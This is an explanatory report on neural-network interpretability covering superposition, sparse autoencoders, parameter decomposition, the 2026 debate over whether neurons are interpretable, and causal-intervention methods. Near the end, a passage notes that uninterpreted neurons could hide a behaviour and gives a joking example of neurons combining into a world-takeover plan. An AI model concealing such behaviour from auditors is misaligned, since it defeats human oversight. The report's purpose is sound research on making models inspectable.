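If design alone made a system easy to describe, someone should be able to work out how a microprocessor is organised without its design documents. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the methods of neuroscience could do this. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that powered early home computers and game consoles. Enthusiasts had reconstructed its wiring from photographs, which made it possible to simulate all 3,510 transistors and record each one. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

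Neuroscientists often study what a brain region does by looking at what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording similarly removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining few hundred stopped only one or two games, so one could list the "Donkey Kong transistors".

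Such a list of Donkey Kong transistors would be accurate but very misleading, because the chip has no parts specific to Donkey Kong. These transistors belong to simple general-purpose components, such as circuits for adding numbers, that happened to matter for how one game starts. The result probably wouldn't carry over to other games. The other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors was strongly related to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although their function wasn't directly related to brightness. A method for summarising the activity of many transistors at once picked up the chip's clock signals. The methods found real structure in the data but missed the hierarchy by which the chip processes information. They didn't show that it fetches instructions, decodes them, and moves numbers between registers and an arithmetic unit.

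The experiment doesn't show that the chip can't be reverse-engineered. Removing single transistors is a crude method, and someone who knows how engineers build processors would know to look for registers. But that knowledge comes from chip design rather than from studying the chip itself. The chip's documentation also let Jonas and Kording recognise that the answers were wrong. For a trained network, researchers have to find other checks, such as applying the same method to a network with random weights.

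### The recipe and the result

Simon distinguishes descriptions that let you recognise a thing, which he compares to blueprints, from descriptions that let you make it, which he compares to recipes. For example, you can describe a circle as the set of points at a given distance from a centre, or as what you get by holding one arm of a compass still and turning the other.

Lillicrap and Kording, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), apply a similar distinction to learning. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They conclude that such networks are much easier to understand through the code that produces them than through their trained weights. They suspect the same is true of brains, and that neuroscientists should therefore pay more attention to the rules of learning and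 development.

People design a neural network's training code but not its weights. The 100 lines of training code leave out the training images, which contain most of what the network learns about objects. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) notes that even with the full training recipe and the finished network, researchers still have to work out what it would mean to understand the network.

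A finished network may have no neat principles to find. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct Fit to Nature* that brains and artificial networks fit the world directly. With enough parameters and enough varied examples, a network can handle new cases by interpolating between those it has seen, without learning the simple rule a scientist would use to describe all of them. They compare this to evolution, which also produces things that work without any understanding of why they work.

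Suppose a system stores the value of x² at every tenth from 0 to 10 and joins these 101 points with straight lines. Its error between the points is never more than 0.0025, so someone who tested it only in this range might conclude that it squares numbers. But if it continues the last line to x = 20, it gives 299 instead of 400. The rule y = x² is the best short description of the system's behaviour from 0 to 10, yet nothing inside the system corresponds to squaring.

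Some networks learn neat principles, even though Hasson and colleagues show that a network can do without them. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly begins to get new cases right. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network usually becomes simpler at this point, as measured by description length and similar quantities. It appears to replace many memorised cases with something more compact. Grokking depends on settings such as the size of the data set and the strength of weight decay, a common addition to the training rule that pulls weights towards zero. How far a network goes beyond direct fit therefore depends at least partly on how people train it.

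### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with the same outputs, which none of the earlier comparisons did. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture, computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents. An algorithm then made altered copies of the parents' networks, sometimes with extra neurons and connections. The site set no target, and one long line of descent happened to produce a picture of a skull.

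The researchers rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures look identical. Because the pixels are the only inputs, plotting a neuron's activation at every pixel shows everything that neuron does.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and continues through the layers. Separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make one eye wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, the neurons form a patchwork with no clear symmetry until the output, and changing any weight only distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues released the results of changing every weight, since the examples in the paper show both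 networks at their best.

The two small networks computed by hand earlier differ in a similar way. They have the same outputs, and both give 1 when exactly one input is on. In the first, both inputs feed the same two neurons, and in the second, each input has a neuron of its own. If we halve the weight from h₁ to the output, the first network gives 0.5 for either input alone, so the two inputs still have the same effect (although it now gives −1 when both are on). After the same change, the second gives 0.5 for one input and 1 for the other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the skull networks similarly, as equivalent under observation but different under intervention.

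Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, through several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. The Picbreeder network comes close to the opposite, a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each idea and little interference between them. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce the fractured kind, perhaps even in large language models.

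To check whether the trained network had neat features that lay along directions instead of in single neurons, the researchers tried an alternative set of directions. They also changed many weights at once in random combinations. The contrast between the networks remained in both tests. The Picbreeder network's history may explain it. Its ancestors produced symmetric pictures long before any of them produced a skull, and later networks inherited the symmetry. The other network was trained directly to produce the skull, so nothing pushed it to learn symmetry first.

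The experiment has serious limits as evidence about large models. The main comparison uses one picture, with two more in an appendix. The target came from a network that was already well organised, so a neat solution was guaranteed to exist, which may not be true of most tasks. A network trained on a single skull does not need to represent how skulls vary. Training on many different skulls might produce a more unified network or just a larger patchwork, and the researchers leave this for future work.

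Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. It may have had separate mechanisms for adding objects and animals, but a single mechanism that some wordings disrupt would produce the same errors. GPT-4 answers both questions correctly, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that its arithmetic might be unified or might be a patchwork with fewer gaps. The skull networks show that either kind of organisation can produce correct outputs, so outputs alone can't show which kind a language model has.

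### What comes from design, and what comes from pressure

Nobody designed the weights of either skull network, so design can't explain the difference between them. An older experiment that Kumar and colleagues describe makes it less likely that the difference comes from using evolution instead of gradient descent. Woolley and Stanley (2011) used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder, but gave it Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, with no people choosing along the way. The resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the originals. The fixed target therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm. The people's choices may too, since Picbreeder's visitors probably preferred symmetrical pictures and so selected for regularity without knowing it.

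The experiments on modularity support the same conclusion. Their networks evolved without a designer, and whether they became modular depended on whether the goal changed or connections were penalised. Engineers face both pressures, because customers want next year's product to do something slightly different, and wires take up space and cost money. Engineers also have to understand what they are building, which pushes them further towards separate parts. Separate parts are therefore common in designed systems, but they come from pressures that can also act without a designer.

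Design provides a record of what each part is for. Jonas and Kording had to apply their methods without this record, then used it to judge the results. But the record covers only the intended use. The manufacturer of Thompson's chip correctly documented its cells as logic gates, but the circuit he evolved on it used them as amplifiers with continuously varying voltages, so the documentation was a poor guide to the circuit.

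Ordinary training puts little pressure on a network to form separate parts. The objective is fixed, and there is little or no penalty for using another connection that the architecture already provides. Training also has no equivalent of the phone calls. A half-trained network doesn't fall apart between steps, so it can do without subassemblies, as Tempus could if nobody rang. But weight decay mildly penalises connections, and the texts that a language model learns from require many of the same skills in different combinations, somewhat like Kashtan and Alon's changing goals. We can't tell from these arguments how modular a language model will be, but they suggest that people can influence it. When OpenAI's researchers forced most of a model's weights to zero, they severely restricted its connections, and the model used simpler sets of components on simple tasks. The researchers still had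 to work out what each component did, because changing the pressure on a network doesn't produce design documents.

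## Which parts should the description name?

To work out what a component does, you first have to decide what counts as a component. Engineers settled this for the 6502 processor when they drew its registers and arithmetic unit, but nobody has settled it for trained networks. Neurons are the obvious candidates. Researchers have also proposed directions, groups of directions and parts of the weights, and by autumn 2026 they were arguing about whether they had given up on neurons too soon.

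### One layer, many coordinate systems

The activations of a layer are the coordinates of a point, and a point has different coordinates on different axes. Let h be the list of activations, and suppose the next step multiplies it by a matrix W. If R is any rotation, we can record the point as Rh and replace the matrix with WR⁻¹. Then

(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh

and the output is the same for every input, although all the numbers in the description have changed.

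The residual stream of a transformer is in almost exactly this position. Heads and feed-forward layers read from it by multiplying by matrices, and what they add to it also comes out of a matrix multiplication. If we rotated the stream and corrected all these matrices, the model would write the same text. The 700th number in the stream therefore has no better claim to a meaning than some weighted mixture of all the numbers. (Common training rules choose a separate step size for each weight, which does favour the original axes a little.)

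There is a better reason to name neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Suppose two neurons have weighted sums a = 1 and b = −1, and the function turns negative numbers into zero. The result is (1, 0). In the coordinates s = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2, the same point is (0, √2). Neither number is negative, so applying the function to s and d would change nothing, and the result in the original coordinates would be (1, −1). For this function, a change of coordinates always leaves the result the same only if it reorders the neurons, multiplies each one by a positive number, or does both.

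This is a good reason to look at neurons first, but it doesn't guarantee that each neuron means something. In the network computed by hand, the direction h₁ − h₂ represented "at least one input is on", and no single neuron had that value.

### The cat-and-car neuron

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. They thought that most of its neurons were understandable. They gave seven kinds of evidence that some neurons detect curves at particular angles. For example, images generated to activate such a neuron as strongly as possible contained curves, and when the researchers rotated a photograph of a curve, the neuron for the next angle responded instead. They also made a fairly good copy of the original neurons by setting the weights by hand.

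Neuron 4e:55 was an exception. It responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images generated to activate it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so Olah and colleagues concluded that it wasn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons like this one make connections hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 combinations of meanings, and nobody can consider these one at a time.

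The researchers based their explanation on a different part of the network. One neuron in an earlier layer detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. It had strong connections to several neurons in the next layer that mostly seemed to detect dogs, and the researchers found no neuron there for cars alone. They proposed that the network had spread the car feature over the dog neurons to save space, and called this superposition. Few photographs contain both a car and a dog, so later layers could usually distinguish which had activated the shared neurons.

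The geometry makes this plausible. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

### Five features in two numbers

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested the idea on a network small enough to see through. The network receives a list x of features, squeezes it into fewer numbers and tries to recover it:

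x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero. With five features and two hidden numbers, W has two rows and five columns, and each column is the direction on the plane that represents one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far the hidden point lies along each of the five directions.

Suppose the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. Give each a length of about 1.2 and set every bias to −0.447. If feature 1 alone is on, with a value of 1, its own score is 1.447. Its two neighbours score 0.447 because they point partly the same way, and the two features on the far side have negative scores. The bias brings the neighbours down to 0 and feature 1 down to exactly 1, and ReLU removes the negative numbers. The recovery is perfect, but it breaks down when two features are on together:

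| Features on | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network loses both features that were on and outputs one that wasn't. Whether this matters depends on how often two or more features are on together. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, that happens for about one input in 1,000. A network that stored features 1 and 2 perfectly and ignored the rest would miss a feature on about 3% of inputs. But if each feature is on half the time, 81% of inputs have at least two on.

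Trained networks followed the same trade-off. When features were always present, a network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it arranged all five in a pentagon.

This shows that gradient descent can produce superposition, and why it would. It is weaker evidence about InceptionV1 because the researchers chose the features, made them independent, and trained the network only to recover them. The two hidden numbers also have no nonlinear function of their own, so they are more like a residual stream than like neurons.

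Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition in language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They trained simple classifiers to detect a feature of the text from the activations of k neurons, and varied k. If a classifier using one neuron does nearly as well as one using many, that neuron may be dedicated to the feature. Early layers represented many features by combinations of neurons, while middle layers had some neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature, such as the language of the text.

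### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, a description should name the features' directions, and somebody has to find them. The usual method is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer at each token, which gives them millions of vectors. They then train a second network to rewrite each vector a as a longer list f, most of whose entries are zero. The encoder computes the list:

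f = ReLU(E(a − d) + e)

The decoder uses it to rebuild the vector:

â = Df + d

Here E and D are matrices, and d and e are lists of biases. Each column of D is a direction in the layer, and the matching entry of f states how much of that direction is present. Training minimises

|a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the error of the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the entries of f, which pushes most of them to zero, and people choose λ to set the strength of the penalty. They also hold the columns of D at length 1, because otherwise longer columns and smaller entries in f would lower the penalty without making f sparser. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate each entry and writes a label for it.

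The penalty can determine which features the autoencoder reports, as the pentagon shows. With directions of length 1, direction 1 plus direction 3 equals 0.618 times direction 2. An activation with features 1 and 3 at full strength is therefore the same point as one with feature 2 at 0.618, and no method could distinguish the two cases from the activations alone. The autoencoder will report feature 2, because the penalty is smaller for a single entry of 0.618 than for two entries of 1. If features are rare, this is usually right, but it can be wrong.

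Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used the method in *Towards Monosemanticity* on a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. A rater scored each neuron or feature for how clear its meaning was, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12. In July 2024, Olah wrote in *The Next Five Hurdles* that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem, and that researchers had since made very significant progress on it.

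### Why the list of features keeps changing

The researcher chooses the length of f, which affects which features appear. In a short list, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a longer list, it split into three, one mainly for digits and another for letters. Such splits may be real distinctions that the shorter list missed. But the method doesn't determine how long the list should be, and an autoencoder with an entry for every vector it was given would rebuild them all perfectly and explain nothing. The minimum description length principle would penalise very long lists, but the researcher would still have to choose how precisely to record the errors.

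The penalty can also leave gaps in what a feature covers. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found features that seemed to stand for "starts with S" but stayed at zero on particular words such as "short". Those words had features of their own, and including the S in the word's own direction incurred a smaller penalty than activating two features. The label "starts with S" would be nearly right, but the examples that activate the feature most strongly would not reveal the exceptions.

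Even long lists of features leave something out. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the real activations with the rebuilt ones, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The missing part may consist of many more rare features, and it may also contain structure that a sum of a few directions cannot express.

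The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights, which is a problem for anyone who wants a definitive list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations with the same settings and changed only those weights. For autoencoders with about 131,000 entries, trained on one feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. The overlap was greater for autoencoders with the penalty described above than for a newer kind that keeps only the k largest entries.

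A feature that appears in only one run could still be real. If each run picked its features at random from a larger stock, an overlap of 30% would mean a stock of around 440,000, and each list would be an incomplete sample of real features. The runs might instead divide the same material differently, as two atlases can divide the same continent into different regions. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to break up the activations rather than as a complete list of what the model uses. Sparse autoencoders also find features that look meaningful in networks with random weights, so a convincing label does not prove that training produced the feature.

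By 2026 the optimism of two years earlier had largely gone. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes features that turned out to be vaguer than their labels, such as a "God" feature that might activate on any awe-inspiring text. It also says that using the features for tasks such as detecting lies generally worked no better than simpler methods.

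Part of the trouble may be the assumption that a feature is a single direction. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire discusses methods that look for small groups of directions instead. In image models, the feature for a rabbit then occupies a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. For a video of a walking wolf, the activations within one such group change as the animal moves. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to split such a feature into many separate directions, and two runs could plausibly split it in different places.

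### Taking apart the weights instead

An autoencoder describes activations, which are the results of the computation, without showing which weights produced them. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

where each piece, in the most common version, has rank 1. Such a piece measures how far the input lies along one direction and writes the result along another.

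This condition alone rules out almost nothing. For example, the rank-10 matrix discussed earlier splits into ten such pieces in infinitely many ways. Parameter decomposition therefore also requires that the model need only a few of the pieces for any particular input.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced a first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. It uses gradients to estimate how much each piece contributes to the output on a given input, then trains the pieces so that the top contributors alone give the same output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these estimates with a small extra network that gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input x. Training then runs the model with each piece multiplied by a random number between g and 1, and penalises any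 difference in the output, any gap between W and the sum of the pieces, and large values of g. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can be at any strength, so the model has to give the right output whether the unimportant pieces are present, absent or partly present. This is a stricter test than deleting them all at once, which might preserve the output only because their effects cancel.

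On the model with five features and two hidden numbers, the method finds one piece per feature, as it should. Braun and colleagues also took apart a network with 50 neurons that they had trained to compute 100 simple functions. The stochastic version needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings, but Bushnaq and colleagues demonstrated it only on slightly larger toy networks. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the method to GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million weights, and found pieces that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball. The method has a good record on toy networks, where researchers know which pieces it should find, but in the language model it has found only some promising pieces and is far from identifying them all.

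The results therefore don't establish a replacement for other units, and perhaps no single unit will work for the whole model. Balsam expects a set of tools: groups of directions for the residual stream, neurons or something close to them for the feed-forward layers, and parameter decomposition for attention. This fits the argument about coordinates, because the feed-forward layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron, while an attention head has no similar operation that would favour particular axes for the vectors it compares.

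### "Neural networks are already clean"

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped discover the car circuit and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons because of a mistake. He takes back both of the famous examples from InceptionV1. He now thinks that neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which the pointed face of a cat shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. By his count, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each for a shape or pose that different objects share.

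Cammarata's objection to the car circuit is that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that supposedly stores the car. If nothing recovers the feature, the network isn't using those neurons as storage, and the connections are probably just reuse of shapes that cars and dogs share. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the same form, and the car circuit, which gave superposition its name, was the only example he and Olah ever showed.

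But almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture, which overloaded the deeper layers and made it hard for them to learn, and weak tools, which made the result look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same images, but with ordinary improvements that designers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. After that, 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is evidence against the idea that networks combine unrelated things when they run out of neurons, because the small versions should then have had many more strange mixtures.

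This is the strongest experiment in the essay, because the two explanations predict different results. It shows that a network of this size can learn the task without unrelated mixtures, but not that the original network had none, since the improved network has different weights. To investigate that question, Cammarata retrained the original architecture and followed its least legible neurons during training. He reports that they were spreading into neighbouring concepts rather than picking up arbitrary ones. However, he judged for himself what was "easily interpretable", and an image classifier has a much narrower job than a language model.

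Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalisation" for the way a neuron spreads from detecting one pattern to detecting related ones. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings, although each step follows naturally from the one before. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to strings of base64 and some Bengali. According to extracts in the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the strings and found words containing "pr".

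### Where the 90% comes from

Cammarata's main evidence from language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The neurons of the hand-computed network could only be zero or positive, but most recent language models use a kind with two weighted sums, the gate g and the value u. The activation is

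SiLU(g) × u

where SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. When g is large and positive the gate is open, and the activation is then positive or negative depending on u. The neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream if the activation is positive, and subtracts it if the activation is negative. These can be quite different jobs, so it makes sense to study them separately. But 90% of poles is not 90% of neurons. If the figure applied to each pole independently, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at both poles, and those two jobs might have nothing to do with each other.

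Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the number. It depends on how weak an activation must be to be excluded from the audit, and on what counts as "one thing". For example, one neuron activates most strongly for Donald Trump and more weakly for MAGA hats and people close to him. The tools also make mistakes. A neuron for the Titanic appeared to have unrelated jobs because the tool used only earlier text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". In smaller sets that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted.

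The press often compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had found interpretable in 2023. thezvi points out that this isn't a like-for-like improvement. The older figure is for the much smaller GPT-2 XL. It also uses a different measure, the share of neurons for which GPT-4's short explanations scored at least 0.7 in the test described earlier. A neuron with one obvious function could fail that test if its explanation gave the right subject but not the right activation strengths.

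Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools, which at least removes the difference in models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gap between 1.7% and 70%. Better tools and an easier standard probably each explain part of it, but nobody can say how much without scoring the same neurons by both methods.

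### How the field responded

The first reactions were enthusiastic. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Cammarata called it an informal essay and a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that he thought some people had taken his claims too far. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful reply, also warns that he may well be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about the implications.

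Chris Potts of Stanford University was much harsher. According to *Media Monitor*, he considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic picture, since by his estimate researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also thought Cammarata's standard for a single meaning was too loose and several of the examples still looked polysemantic.

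Nanda's complaint about the standard is partly about words, since whether "diy" and "do it yourself" are one meaning or two is a matter of taste. But it also raises the factual question of whether someone who knows a neuron's main job can predict its other jobs better than chance. Recursive generalisation implies that they can, and superposition implies that they can't. Finding a theme afterwards is weaker evidence than predicting the jobs in advance, because people are good at finding themes. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he spotted the V shape in about five seconds, after he and others had looked at the same images for years without seeing it.

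He revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the new version clarifies that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This is a more modest claim than that the neuron simply detects V shapes. It also means that the original description, which mentioned whiskers and cat legs as well, is still of some use.

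Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer because its business is interpretability. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. That interest isn't evidence that the results are false, but it is a reason for people outside the company to choose the neurons and do the scoring.

The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It claims that neurons in feed-forward layers are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, added support two weeks later. It examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated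 concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

It is easy to read too much into their result, because a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions and still pass. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, even though its output has the same effect in both cases. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, so earlier researchers may have called some neurons unreadable because they looked only at inputs.

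Even if every neuron stood for exactly one concept, there would still be superposition in the rest of the model. Each feed-forward layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, and all of them write to a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. The stream has room for only 5,120 directions at right angles to one another, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be at right angles. With one concept per neuron, the stream would have to carry more concepts than it has dimensions. Cammarata argues against arbitrary mixtures in neurons, and someone could accept that whole argument and still need directions, or groups of directions, to describe the stream.

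### A label can fit without being complete

Much of the argument fails to distinguish whether a label fits a neuron, whether it covers everything the neuron does, and whether labelled neurons explain the model's behaviour. Recent work has made the most progress on fit. A successful prediction is evidence of fit, for example that a neuron labelled "V shape" will respond to the corner of a pool table. Tigges and colleagues test their descriptions partly by simulation, which checks whether someone can predict activations from a description, and partly by writing new inputs to match the description. They also compare neurons with random directions, which matters because a patient reader might find a theme in almost anything.

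Coverage is harder to establish. Suppose a neuron activates 100 times at a strength of 10, always on the Titanic, and 10,000 times at a strength of 0.5 on other things. The label "Titanic" fits every strong activation, but those add up to 1,000 and the weak ones to 5,000, so the label accounts for a sixth of the neuron's total activation. The weak activations may cancel out or make no difference to the network's output, but that needs to be tested.

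Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that seven kinds of evidence could not fully exclude a rare second use for their curve detectors. Tigges and colleagues test what happens when they remove activations below a certain strength. They also describe restoring the model's reasoning by putting back some "double-negative" activations, which suggests that a simple cut-off removes at least some useful activations.

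The remainder is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and so about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. Even if the audit is right, the 2 to 4% that nobody understands amount to about 65,000 to 130,000 poles. This may not matter to someone who wants to know how the model usually recognises a subject, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to rule out a hidden behaviour, which could depend on a few of the poles missing from the description.

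Behaviour also depends on how neurons combine. Hindustan Times illustrates Nanda's worry with a deliberately silly example, in which a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a neuron for socks. Both labels could be accurate without revealing the plan. Qwen3-32B has more than a trillion pairs of neurons, too many for anyone to check one by one.

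Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off to see which ones a model needs to recall a fact, and usually had to switch off many before it got the fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so someone reading their labels would at least recognise the subject. But the labels alone wouldn't show how the model got from the question to the answer, because that depends on which neurons affect which others, and in what order.

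## How is the algorithm behind one behaviour found and stated?

Researchers usually work out how a network's parts affect one another for one behaviour at a time. They choose the behaviour and a way to measure it, then find the components that matter. They propose an algorithm those components could be carrying out, test it by changing the components, and state which inputs and networks the algorithm covers.

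The measure has to be a number, because most changes to a network make it slightly worse without breaking it. For a language model, researchers might compare the scores of two possible next words, or use the loss on a set of similar prompts. The nine-weight network from the beginning of this report is small enough to show the remaining steps. Its neuron h₁ counts the inputs that are on, h₂ is 1 only when both are on, and the output is h₁ − 2h₂.

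### Removing parts and swapping activations

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. The simplest way is to set its activation to zero. If we do this to h₂, the output is just h₁, and the network gives 0, 1, 1 and 2 on its four inputs. Only the last is wrong, so h₂ seems to matter only when both inputs are on. Mean ablation instead holds the activation at its average, which for h₂ is 0.25. The outputs are then −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and all four are wrong.

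The results differ because h₂ is normally zero on three of the four inputs, so setting it to zero changes nothing there. In a larger network, a component may never be zero, and the damage may then come from the unusual value instead of the missing information. Researchers therefore often use the mean instead. Both methods can identify parts whose removal breaks a behaviour, but they don't show what those parts do, as the misleading list of "Donkey Kong transistors" demonstrated.

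Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. With both inputs on, the network outputs 0. If we copy in h₂ from a run with only the first input on, the output becomes 2. Copying h₁ instead gives −1, and copying both gives 1, which is the other run's output. The two neurons together therefore account for the difference between the runs' outputs.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs Austin. The researchers suppressed the model's features for Texas and activated its features for California, which they had found by changing Dallas to Oakland in the prompt. The model then output Sacramento. Ablation alone could have shown that the Texas features matter,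 but the swap also shows that a later step uses them to choose a state's capital.

### Testing a whole algorithm

An interchange intervention uses this kind of swap to test a proposed algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it with two inputs, a base and a source. The model runs on the base, but some of its internal variables are set to the values they would have on the source. Researchers make the same swap in the network and in the algorithm. If the outputs agree for every base and source, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that its steps correspond to steps in the network's computation.

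Suppose we propose that the nine-weight network computes A, which is 1 if at least one input is on, and B, which is 1 if both are on, and then outputs A − B. We also have to say where the network stores A and B. The neuron h₂ always equals B, and h₁ looks like a good match for A because it is active exactly when at least one input is on.

To test this match, we can take a base with both inputs off and a source with both on, and copy only A's value from the source into the base. In the algorithm, A becomes 1 and B stays at 0, so the output is 1. In the network, h₁ becomes 2 and h₂ stays at 0, so the output is 2. The outputs disagree, so the match is wrong. If we match A to the direction h₁ − h₂ instead, its value in the source is 1. With h₂ still at 0, h₁ has to be 1, and the network outputs 1 as predicted.

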